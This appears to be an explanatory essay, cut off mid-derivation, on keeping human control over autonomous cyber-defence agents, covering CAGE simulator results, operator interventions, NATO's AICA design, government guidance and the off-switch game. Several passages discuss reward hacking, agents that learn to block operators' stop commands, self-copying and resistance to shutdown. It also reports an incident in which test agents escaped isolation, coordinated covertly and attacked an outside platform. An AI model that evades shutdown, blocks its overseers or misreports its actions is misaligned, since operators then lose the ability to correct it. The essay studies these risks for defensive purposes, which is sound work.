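# Human control over autonomous cyber-defence agents that can disrupt the systems they protect

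## Autonomous cyber-defence agents and the damage they can do to their own network

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that watches a computer network for signs of attack and acts on it in response, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Such an agent, or *defender*, may wipe and reinstall a machine, block traffic between two parts of the network, or cut a machine off from everything else to contain an attacker (*isolation*).

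The argument for autonomous defenders is mostly about speed. An intrusion moves across machines in minutes (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*), and the staff on watch see it through alerts that are mostly noise. The agents' powers are also the reason for caution, because wiping or isolating a machine interrupts its users' work whether or not an attacker was ever on it. *Disruption* is the loss of a legitimate service through the defender's own action. *Tampering* is an unauthorised change by the defender to protected equipment, data or settings.

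The *operator* is the human who oversees the defender and may approve, stop, redirect or reverse its actions. Operators are much slower than software, but they often know things about their network that sensors don't report. Always waiting for the operator would lose the speed that justified building the defender, but if it never waits, it will sometimes shut down a service that the operator could have told it to leave alone.

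### From response scripts to learned policies

Automated response is already common. Security teams write *playbooks*, fixed scripts that run when a known attack signature appears, and Rice and colleagues note that playbooks in production already isolate or reinstall machines with no person involved. Cheah, Stone and colleagues, who work on vehicles and other physical equipment, write in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* that rule-based methods have rigorous foundations but are rigid, hard to write for old or custom-built systems, and weak against attacks the rule writers did not foresee. A script can cut off the wrong machine, but an engineer can read it beforehand and see what would trigger it.

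A defender, in the sense used here, chooses each action based on everything it currently observes. Its rule for choosing is its *policy*, which in most research systems is a neural network whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line. A NATO research group has designed a reference architecture for such agents, but Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, the main training method in the field. Nearly all the evidence about how these defenders behave therefore comes from simulators and small test networks. Some groups have tried language models as defenders instead. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, consider them too slow and too hard to trust for live response, and use one only as a tutor during training.

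### What a defender observes and what it can do

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the information each defender receives in CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition held in 2024. The defender gets two indicators for every machine, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious network connection. It also receives the current phase of the organisation's mission, a record of the traffic it has blocked and the traffic it should block under the policy, and optional short messages from other defenders. The indicators produce false alarms and miss some malicious activity, and nothing the defender receives directly shows that an attacker controls a given machine.

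The main actions, with the number of simulated time steps each one takes, are these:

| Action | Effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts; runs by default | 1 |
| Analyse | Looks for malware on one machine | 2 |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert when an attacker touches it | 2 |
| Remove | Destroys malicious processes, files and services on a machine | 3 |
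| Restore | Returns a machine to a known good state, at a significant cost in availability | 5 |
| Block traffic | Stops traffic to and from a zone, including that of legitimate users | 1 |

This list does not include isolating a single machine. Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator from British defence research, includes that action and another that reconnects the machine. Designers can also remove actions from the list before the agent chooses, a technique called action masking.

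Monitoring and analysis are nearly harmless, but in the lower half of the table, the actions most likely to remove an attacker also take something away from users.

### Rewards, payoffs and beliefs

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, give the quantity to maximise as a discounted sum, which for an agent at the start of an episode is

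G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their illustration of a typical cyber-defence reward is −2 when an attacker takes a machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for leaving the network alone.

This training has to happen in a simulator because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. Martinez and colleagues warn that it will badly degrade service for ordinary users before it learns to behave reasonably. Dudman and Bull note that the reward exists only during training and evaluation, and that a defender running on a real network neither receives nor needs one. This has some bearing on human control, because the deployed agent still acts on the reward values its designers chose, and if one was wrong, it gets no reward signal that could correct the error.

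A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is, and a reward is a payoff delivered step by step. A *belief* is a probability distribution over something the agent does not know, here mainly the attacker's location. For each possible action, an agent that reasons explicitly with both multiplies the payoff of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the largest total. A trained neural network need not do this. It maps observations to actions, and any belief it holds is implicit in that mapping. This makes the network harder for an operator to oversee, because an operator can dispute a stated probability of 0.4 but can do little with several hundred thousand network weights.

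### The CAGE networks and their prices

Much of the field's experimental work uses CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges. The challenges come from The Technical Cooperation Programme, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three subnets: ordinary users' computers, enterprise servers, and an operational subnet containing the attacker's target server. The attacker begins on a user's machine and works inward. A single defender chooses from 145 actions over an episode that usually lasts 100 steps. Martinez and colleagues describe the reward as covering both compromise and the harm of excessive response. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the penalties: 0.1 points per step for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised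 enterprise machine or operational server, 10 when the attacker disables the operational server's function, and 1 for every Restore. Only the Restore penalty accounts for service lost through the defender's own actions, and it is a crude measure because it is the same for every machine.

Whether the defender should restore a user's machine depends on how likely it thinks an attacker is there and on the penalties for acting and not acting. Leaving an attacker on the machine carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the defender is certain that an attacker is there and will stay, a Restore makes up for its own penalty of 1 after ten steps. If the defender thinks there is only a 50% chance that the attacker is there, this takes twenty steps. The calculation leaves out the larger danger that the attacker moves on to a server. The defender could wipe the machine needlessly because it has the wrong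 probability, or because the penalties are wrong even though the probability is right.

CAGE 4 is larger and more like a working organisation. Four defenders each guard one subnet of up to 16 machines, and a fifth guards three such subnets. The attack starts in a contractor's network that has no defender. Simulated users try to work throughout. According to Rice and colleagues, the reward deducts points when users lose work or cannot reach services, and when the attacker successfully strikes operations. The deductions change with the phase of the mission, giving more weight to one operational zone in one phase and to the other in the next. All five defenders receive the same reward, so each has to learn its own part from a number that mostly reflects what happened in the rest of the network.

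### What the scores measure

Researchers use a reward twice, once to train a defender and again to grade it. Both uses came under scrutiny in 2026.

Bates and colleagues compared training with *dense* rewards, which assign values to many states and actions, and *sparse* rewards, which reward only a few outcomes. The simplest sparse reward gives +1 for a step on which the attacker holds no machine and 0 otherwise; the CAGE 2 version also requires that the attacker is still in the user subnet. Each setting had 25 independent training runs and 1,000 test episodes per trained defender. Because totals from different rewards are not comparable, they scored every defender on the largest number of machines the attacker held at any moment within a step. This measure includes compromises that the defender reverses before the step ends, which the usual scoring misses.

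In Yawning Titan, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines, the attacker held 2.00 machines when defenders were trained on a sparse reward with both a bonus and a penalty, and 6.21 when they were trained on the most elaborate dense reward. In CAGE 2 the gap was much smaller, with 1.29 for the simplest sparse reward and 1.41 for the standard reward, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective, lower-risk defenders that also use costly actions sparingly.

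The first half of that conclusion is well supported in Yawning Titan, but the half about costly actions is less well supported. In CAGE 2, the sparsely trained defenders did restore less, about 66 times per 100 steps against 86, although nothing in their reward discouraged restoring. But the attacker disabled the operational server 0.28 times per episode against them, compared with 0.03 times against the standard defenders, and their worst 5% of episodes were worse. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, the sparsely trained defenders restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 81 for the densely trained ones, and achieved the best attainable score. On a real network, the same policy would keep at least one machine out of service all day. A count of compromised machines does not measure whether users can log in, so it cannot show how much a defender disrupts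 the network it protects.

Rice and colleagues examined how CAGE 4 defenders are graded, using the two whose code and trained weights are public. These are KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, which splits the task between a higher and a lower level of control. When they reran the defenders, both scored close to their published results. KEEP averaged −191.34, compared with −193.68 on the challenge leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, compared with −129.53 originally.

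A CAGE 4 defender is busy while an action runs. If it issues another order in that time, the simulator silently discards the order but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. Both public defenders have a built-in check that stops them from issuing orders while busy. Rice and colleagues reran H-MARL Expert with this check switched off. The simulator executed the same actions at the same steps in all 100 episodes, so nothing changed on the simulated network, but the score fell from −136.43 to −282.41.

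Each Restore that runs also loses the defender a point, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert in a paired comparison, so most of H-MARL Expert's lead comes from restoring less often. That is a real merit, since each Restore causes downtime. But the penalty is the same for an idle laptop as for a heavily used server, and readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how much of the ranking depends on it.

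The audit also found that 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes came from the way it chooses actions, which it draws at random from probabilities produced by its neural network. The rest came from differences between the scenarios. Forcing KEEP to always take its most probable action lowered its score from −187.32 to −552.22. This variation may matter more to an operator than the ranking, because someone who has seen KEEP handle an incident well once still knows rather little about what it will do next time.

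### Four causes of self-inflicted harm

Most outages that a cyber-defence agent causes on its own network look alike to the operator, who sees a service stop and finds the agent identified in the log. But these outages have different causes and need different remedies.

A defence agent may misjudge which machines are compromised. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, KEEP restored about 77 machines per 500-step episode, and an attacker was present just before completion in 45.6% of cases, so roughly 42 of the restores wiped clean machines. This is still better than chance, since attackers held only 18.9% of KEEP's machines at a typical moment. The evidence KEEP works from is poor. When Rice and colleagues tracked which machines had raised an alert since their last cleaning, they found an attacker on those machines only 28.5% of the time, and the list missed nearly half of the actual compromises.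 CAGE 4's simulated users set off false alarms by design, so real figures could be better or worse. Wiping a clean machine can also be a reasonable decision, because acting on a 40% suspicion makes sense when a compromise would be harmful enough. Attacks are even harder to identify in physical plant. Cheah and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake signal, which is always an anomaly but usually not an attack.

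A defender can also read the network correctly but put the wrong value on a service. The default reward in Yawning Titan deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and Bates and colleagues note that neither figure has a clear justification. The part of the reward they reproduce also gives half a point for doing nothing, and deducts points for compromised machines only once the attacker holds more than 30% of them. Under those rules alone, a defender could earn points by doing nothing while an attacker held a quarter of the network. Hicks and colleagues call this sort of outcome reward hacking, where the agent earns a high reward without doing the job. They also warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to defend successfully while severely disrupting normal traffic, because nothing in its training gave that traffic any value. Choosing reward values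 more carefully has limited benefit if the defender cannot tell machines apart. Dudman and Bull had their agent act on the first machine that fitted its description of the target, because nothing in a CAGE 4 observation would let it rank one machine above another.

A defender can also read the situation correctly, value the system correctly and still cause disruption, because it accepts the loss as a means of removing the attacker. The defenders that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward wiped the operational server, which the exercise is meant to protect, about 12 times in every 100 steps. The reward deducted 1 point for each wipe, called a Restore, and 10 for a successful attack on the server, so this was a sensible trade, and the attacker almost never succeeded. It is unclear how typical this behaviour is. Martinez and colleagues report a final score of −21.5 per episode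 for the same training algorithm against the same attacker. If both groups total the reward in the same way, that score leaves room for only about twenty Restores on all machines combined, so the heavy restoring may be partly due to the untuned settings that Bates and colleagues used. Similar trades are possible in other designs. Cheah and colleagues list switching off the vehicle's own navigation module as a possible defence against false position messages in a military convoy. An operator would normally expect to decide whether such a loss is acceptable.

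The last cause is a compromised defender. An attacker who gains control of the defender's code or command channel also gains its privileges, and can isolate servers and change settings while appearing to be the security system. Better sensors and better-set penalties for disruption do not prevent this, because the attacker intends the harm. In a weaker form of the attack, the attacker does not control the defender but forges alerts that mislead it into damaging the network. Hicks and colleagues mention an early training environment, FARLAND, whose simulated attackers manipulated the defender's observations in this way. The CAGE attackers target the network but not the defender itself, so CAGE scores do not measure this danger.

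### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known case of defensive software disabling the machines it protected is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which fits none of these four headings. The security company sent out a faulty configuration file for its Falcon sensor, a program that runs with deep privileges on Windows computers to detect attacks. The sensor tried to read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on.

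The outage came from an ordinary programming fault in the sensor, which occurred on a great many computers at about the same time. Because the sensor had not mistaken a healthy machine for an infected one or weighed one loss against another, the outage is evidence of what software with a defender's privileges can do before anyone reacts, and of how much a human correction can fix afterwards, but not of how autonomous defenders decide. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not receive a fix, and technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand. An operator with the authority to reverse a defender's action faces the same difficulty whenever that action has cut the connection needed to reverse it.

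### A control server at a water utility

An autonomous agent might guard the network of a water utility, where one server passes commands from the control room to the pumps and valves and sends back tank levels and pressures. The agent might notice an unfamiliar process on this server and a connection to an outside address. The cause may equally be an attacker or a maintenance contractor with a new diagnostic tool.

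The defender can isolate the server, which shuts out any attacker but also leaves the control room unable to see the plant or command it remotely. Or it can keep the server running and monitor it, which keeps the water supply under normal control but gives any attacker more time to reach the pumps. Either choice can turn out badly, and the defender cannot tell from the alerts alone which one will.

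The operator may be able to settle the matter quickly, perhaps by confirming that the contractor signed in at the gate an hour ago or that the pumps can run safely on their local controllers until the morning. The defender has no access to such facts unless somebody has built them into its observations. But at three in the morning the operator's answer may be slow or wrong. Cheah and colleagues point out that in physical plant the first person to face an attack usually has no training in cybersecurity and may be overloaded with other work.

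Besides isolating the server or watching it, the defender can leave the decision to the operator even when it could act alone. Whether this *deference* is the best choice depends on how likely the defender thinks an attack is, how valuable it thinks the server is, and how far it can rely on the operator.

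## How human operators can intervene

Leaving a decision to the operator helps only if the operator can act on it. An *intervention* is anything an operator does to change what the defender does, whether before, during or after it acts. Interventions differ in when the operator has to act, how much the operator needs to know, and what happens if nobody responds.

### Forms of intervention

Under *prior approval*, the defender proposes an action and does nothing until the operator agrees. With a *veto window*, it announces the action, waits for a set time, and goes ahead unless the operator objects. The two lead to different outcomes when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the defender at the water utility wants to isolate the control server, and on half of all nights nobody answers within ten minutes. On those nights, prior approval leaves the server connected even if an attacker is working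 towards the pumps, while a veto window cuts it off even if the unfamiliar process is only the contractor's diagnostic tool. Choosing between them means deciding in advance which mistake would be worse, and the answer may differ between machines.

*Interruption* means stopping the defender while it is acting. An operator can cancel a single action only if it lasts long enough for them to respond. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five simulated steps, which leaves some time to cancel it, but a traffic block takes only one. Cancelling can also do harm, because a machine left halfway through reinstallation may not start. The operator can instead halt the whole agent, but then the network loses its defender, perhaps during an attack.

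*Redirection* keeps the defender working but gives it something else to do. At the water utility, the operator might tell it to block the suspicious outside address and leave the server connected to the pumps. This takes more knowledge than interruption does, because the operator must have a better action in mind.

*Reversal* undoes a completed action, for instance by reconnecting a machine or lifting a traffic block. The operator can also change the defender's goals or permissions, which affects all its later decisions. For a defender trained by reinforcement learning, permissions are much easier to change than goals. An operator can remove "isolate the control server" from the list of available actions in seconds, but a new penalty for isolating the server has no effect until somebody retrains the policy, because the agent receives rewards and penalties only during training.

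Security agencies tend to use broader categories. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses three, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A person *in the loop* approves actions before they occur, a person *on the loop* monitors the agent and can step in, and a system with humans *out of the loop* runs without human review. Operators with a veto window and those with only a stop button are both on the loop, but only operators with a veto can keep the control server connected throughout.

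### After the pumps have stopped

Suppose the defender has isolated the control server, and this plant's pumps shut down when they lose contact with it. Much of what the operator could have done a minute earlier would no longer help.

| Intervention | Before the defender isolates the server | After the pumps have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The operator can refuse | Too late for the isolation, but the operator can refuse a next step, such as wiping the server |
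| Veto window | The operator can object, if the warning arrives in time | Too late for the isolation, but the operator can object to a next step |
| Interruption | The operator can halt the defender before it acts | Prevents further damage but leaves the pumps off |
| Redirection | The operator can order a narrower block | The defender may be able to reopen the path to the pumps |
| Reversal | There is nothing to reverse | Reconnects the server, after which staff may still have to restart the pumps |
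| New goals or permissions | The operator can forbid isolating this server | Prevents a repeat but leaves the pumps off |

Only redirection and reversal address the outage, and both may depend on the connection that the defender has just cut. The utility can prepare by keeping a separate management link to the server, or by making every isolation expire after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. An expiry time restores the service even when nobody is available, but it also lets an attacker back in after a wait.

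The operator can reconnect the server with one command, but even a quick reversal restores only the network, and the tanks have been emptying in the meantime. If pressure in the mains has dropped, dirty water may have seeped in through leaks, and the utility may have to flush and test the pipes before it can call the supply safe. By then, a technician who can run the pumps by hand may be more useful than any control over the defence agent.

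### When a stop button works

To stop a defence agent, an operator needs a control channel, which is a path for sending orders to the agent or to the equipment it has changed. To use the channel, the operator needs a timely alert, enough information to choose an order, and the authority and credentials to give it. The agent must also have no reason to avoid or disable the channel.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. At the water utility, the management link might run through the server that the defender has isolated, leaving no channel. The link might work, but the night operator might lack the password, or see only "host isolated" and not know why. Even if the link works and the operator is ready, the defender might have learned to block traffic from the part of the network where the operator's console sits.

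A defender could learn to block the console that operators use to halt it, even with no concern for its own survival. If halts tended to lower its total reward during training, and blocking the console made halts less likely, the training algorithm would favour blocking it. Nobody would have to intend this, and the block might look like an ordinary precaution in the logs. The CAGE defenders were never in this situation, because the simulator has no operator who can halt anything. Their results therefore provide no evidence about whether they would accept or resist a stop order.

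Designers can also keep the agent from interfering with the operator, for example by putting the stop control on equipment the agent cannot reach. This is harder for a cyber-defence agent than for most software, because its job requires broad powers over the network that carries the operator's orders. If it can block any connection an attacker might use, it can probably block the operator's as well.

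### The NATO agent

Between 2016 and 2019, the NATO group behind the reference architecture mentioned earlier worked on a defender for situations where contact with operators is assumed to be poor. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that runs on a single military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone. They assume that malware has compromised, or may have compromised, at least one computer on board. The enemy may be jamming the radio, or the platform may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Any crew on board probably has neither the skills nor the time to fight the malware.

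The agent, called AICA, works in a cycle. It gathers data about the platform and itself and compares them with known patterns of trouble. When it finds a problem, it draws up one or more response plans. It ranks them by criteria such as cost, delay and risk, drops whatever does not suit the circumstances, and carries out the result. While the plan runs, the agent monitors its effects and adjusts it if they are unsatisfactory.

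In this general cycle, a plan can pass from selection to execution without human approval. Operators become involved through a separate collaboration and negotiation function, which the agent uses when, for instance, one of its components cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone. The agent can then send data to other agents, a command centre or possibly a human operator. Its stealth and security component, which hides it from the enemy, also contains the policies on whom it may contact and when it may ask for help.

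Kott and colleagues say that a remote controller, human or automated, should be able to observe, direct and modify everything the agent does, and update its software. The controller should be able to redirect the agent and change its goals and permissions, and their list of requirements gives the same control to a human on the platform itself. The agent must also send data on request that help the controller judge how trustworthy it is. But Kott and colleagues recognise that remote control is "often impossible", so they require the agent to plan and carry out most or all of its actions alone. It can delete or quarantine software, but only within rules of engagement and on the computer where it runs. They accept that it may break a friendly computer or destroy important data, and weigh that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

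Their worked example closely resembles the water utility. A military vehicle is parked for maintenance, and malware enters through the maintenance equipment. Agents on the vehicle notice it scanning the network and then changing a configuration file without authorisation. They send alerts to the vehicle's systems and to a command centre, which sends queries back. When the malware keeps probing for further targets, the agents isolate their systems from one another and begin automatic recovery, and the maintenance team receives an alert and starts its own investigation. People learn much about the attack, but nobody approves the isolation. Isolation does little harm on a parked vehicle, but on a moving one it could separate the driver from the steering. Kott and colleagues expect some recoveries to happen during a mission with minimal human involvement.

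Several requirements that help AICA survive an enemy also make it harder for its own side to control. The clearest example is stealth, because the agent must keep malware from noticing it, and each report or request for approval may give it away. A well-hidden agent therefore sends few messages, which leaves its operator with a less complete picture. Stealth interferes most with prior approval and veto windows, because both require the agent to send a message and allow time for a reply in every case. Operators can also limit the agent's permissions before the mission, which requires no contact during it.

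Self-preservation can make an agent harder for its operator to stop. Kott and colleagues require the agent to resist compromise and defend itself, because capable malware will try to find and destroy it. But an attacker who can imitate the controller could easily disable an agent that readily obeyed shutdown orders, while an agent that is suspicious of such orders will sometimes reject a real one. Cryptographic signatures on orders reduce the problem only while the attacker has not stolen the signing key. If designers reward the agent simply for staying in operation, it will have a reason to resist being stopped by anyone, including an authenticated operator.

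The architecture makes the agent harder to stop from a single point. Under exceptional and well-specified conditions, the agent should be able to copy itself to another friendly computer. One proposed arrangement replaces a master agent with a network of equals. Kott and colleagues favour this arrangement because isolated agents can continue to protect part of the system. For the same reason, a stop order that reaches one agent may leave the others running.

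Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues that human intervention in real time is unlikely to help, mainly because people are too slow. He proposes that supervisors watch the agent's behaviour and then, while it continues to run, change its goals, criteria or constraints, or give it more examples to learn from. In exceptional cases the agent might contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode, or destroy itself. Kott also wants a clear protocol for transferring responsibility between the agent and a remote centre, because the centre may have to take over when the agent is losing, and the two could interfere with each other if both acted at once.

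This leaves the operator with the forms of intervention that help least during an outage. New constraints might prevent the next mistaken isolation, but they would not restart the pumps. Changing the defender's goals also depends on its cooperation as much as stopping it does, because an agent that judges its options by its current goals may rate a change to those goals poorly.

Much of the NATO design follows from battlefield conditions that a water utility does not face. The utility's telephones usually work and its staff can drive to the site, so it has much less reason to accept a defender that contacts its operators sparingly. An attacker on the control server could still read messages sent through it, so it may be better to send the defender's questions by another route.

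### Authorisation by risk

Where an agent can contact its operator, somebody has to decide which actions require contact. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report of the Alan Turing Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, addresses this question. It draws on interviews with 23 specialists from government, industry, universities, defence research and international law, and lists six requirements for a trustworthy system. The most relevant here are *directability*, which means that operators can redirect or terminate the system, and *observability*, which means that it gives them enough data for an accurate, current picture of events. A third, *auditability*, requires a record of the agent's decisions and its reasons for them that people can review later. The system must also adapt to new threats, be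 secure against theft and compromise, and work on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

Directability requires a control channel, and observability partly equips the operator to use it. None of the six requirements directly requires that the agent have no reason to resist intervention. The security requirement comes closest, but it concerns outsiders who steal or subvert the agent, and an agent that nobody has tampered with may still have learned to avoid being halted.

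In their report for CSET and the Turing Institute, Lohn and colleagues accept that an autonomous defender needs authority to take some actions alone, because seeking approval at every step would slow it down. Even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without further approval. Lohn and colleagues suggest a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving vehicles, with the level for each action depending on the action's complexity and the harm an error would cause. An organisation might raise or lower the level as the threat changes, and might decide that some actions always need human authorisation. It could also slow its network, or switch to fully manual operation during an attack, so that people have time to keep up.

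At the water utility, the harm an error could cause is a better guide than the complexity of the action. Isolating the control server is very simple, but it can stop the pumps. A scale that gave much weight to complexity might let the defender isolate the server without approval, yet require approval for a complex but harmless investigation. Lohn and colleagues recommend that policymakers set the thresholds. They note that companies currently choose the level of autonomy, and that outsiders often cannot inspect their reasons.

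### Official guidance on approval, reversal and shutdown

By 2026, government agencies had begun to publish more specific recommendations. The most detailed is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so it applies only by analogy to most defence agents studied in research. When it released the guidance on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out giving an agent the power to isolate a water utility's control server.

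The agencies recommend that agents get a human's approval before taking any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, opening an outgoing network connection or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

That last recommendation affects any scheme in which the defender decides when to ask for consent. Such a defender could still comply if the operator fixed a list of actions that always need consent and left the rest to the defender's judgement. The agencies also rely on the agent's judgement to some extent, because they recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human in uncertain situations. An agent that is wrongly certain will not recognise that it should stop. Stopping also creates a risk for a cyber-defence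 agent that it does not create for an office assistant, because the attacker carries on in the meantime.

The agencies recommend that people classify an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility, and choose safeguards accordingly. They also ask for versioning and rollback, so that an operator can return to a version of the agent known to behave well. Rollback prevents further mistakes, but it does not reconnect a machine that the faulty version has isolated. The water utility example also shows that isolating a machine may have irreversible effects in the pipes even when the network change is fully reversible, so a classification based on the network command alone would put the isolation in too low a category.

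For shutdown, the guidance combines live monitoring with the ability to interrupt a task in progress. Automatic triggers can pause an agent or restrict its permissions when it behaves unusually. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, override their constraints or alter their logs. These measures limit an agent's opportunity to escape control, whether or not it has a reason to do so.

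The NCSC, one of the guidance's co-authors, has since released its own interim recommendations, to serve until formal guidance is ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that they were released on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions. Turner reports that an agent's instructions should state when it must stop and seek human approval, but that organisations should not rely on instructions alone. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight with technically enforced controls, real-time monitoring, and named people responsible for the agent's activity.

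The NCSC's firmest advice on intervention is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner notes that operators may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model, as well as end its process. If the agent has just isolated a server, the server will stay isolated after the shutdown because the block is a setting on the network equipment. A shutdown procedure therefore needs a list of the changes the agent has made and a way to undo them without its help.

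Some of the NCSC's advice is about making sure an operator is available. Turner reports an NCSC suggestion that organisations first run autonomous agents in office hours, when more people can watch, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. At first, this would avoid the water utility's three-in-the-morning problem, but the agent would be switched off when staff were away, and attackers could choose to strike then. In earlier guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it.

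The NCSC has also addressed agents for cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first. These actions often advise a person and change nothing directly. By this standard, a defender at the water utility could monitor and analyse the control server on its own, but would have to leave isolating it to the operator. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, adds that more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He gives the example of whether AI could show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to its systems. Without that knowledge, a block that looks harmless may cut off a forgotten service.

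### The European Union's AI Act

The agencies' recommendations are voluntary. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets similar requirements that are binding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

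The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under recital 55 of the text adopted in 2024, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only detects and responds to intruders at a water utility would therefore fall outside this category, and Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would not apply to it on that ground.

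The exclusion is not binding in itself, because it appears in a recital, which only guides how a law is interpreted. It also applies only to components intended solely for cybersecurity. The same recital gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, so a defender that also monitored pressure could have a weaker claim to the exclusion. Because the test is a component's purpose rather than its capabilities, the exclusion could cover a purely defensive agent even if it can isolate the water utility's control server and so stop the pumps as effectively as a faulty pump controller.

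### Testing whether a defender will stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should test its stop control with a *stand-down drill* before giving an agent access to any system. The drill checks that an agent told to stop has stopped all activity and can no longer reach the systems it was working on. If several agents will work together, the organisation should test them together.

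The article's main example is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in internal cyber-security tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how a defence agent on a utility's network would behave. The agents also got around barriers, which is different from refusing an order to stop. But the incident shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what many of them do together.

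A successful drill is good evidence that the control channel works and that the operator can use it, but weaker evidence about whether the defender has a reason to resist. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents based on language models may behave differently under evaluation, and that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown. They therefore recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. A defender trained by reinforcement learning may have no concept of being tested, but a real attack can still put it in situations the drill did not cover. How it then behaves depends on how it values being stopped compared with carrying on.

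## Why an agent unsure of its goal may wait for a human

A defence agent may be able to block its operator's orders, so control would be easier if the agent preferred, by its own calculation, to leave doubtful decisions to the operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an agent can have this preference. If an agent is unsure how good its plan is and believes that a human can judge the plan better, it can expect a higher payoff from waiting for the human to decide than from acting alone. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it permits human correction. In these games, it means that the agent expects at least as high a payoff from asking as from anything it could do alone.

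### The off-switch game

The game has two players, an agent and a human. The agent has one action in mind and moves first. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The payoff is u if the action happens and 0 if the agent is off. Both players get the same payoff because the agent aims to do what is best for the human. The human knows u but cannot simply write it down for the agent, which has only a belief about it.

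Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the same structure fits any case in which an agent can leave a decision to a person. At the water utility, the action is isolating the control server, and "off" means the defender stands down and the server stays connected. The value u measures how much better or worse it is to isolate the server than to leave it connected. It is probably positive if an attacker is on the server and negative if the strange process belongs to the contractor.

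Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly consider an agent that is unsure what the human wants, whereas this defender is mostly unsure of the facts. Either kind of doubt makes u uncertain, so the calculation is the same. They note that even an agent that knew exactly what a person wanted could choose disastrously if it lacked a fact that the person had.

### A perfectly rational operator

Write E[…] for an average over the defender's belief. Isolating the server at once has an expected payoff of E[u], and standing down has a payoff of 0. If the defender waits, a perfectly rational operator approves the isolation when u is positive and refuses it when u is negative, so the outcome is whichever of u and 0 is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], and

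E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

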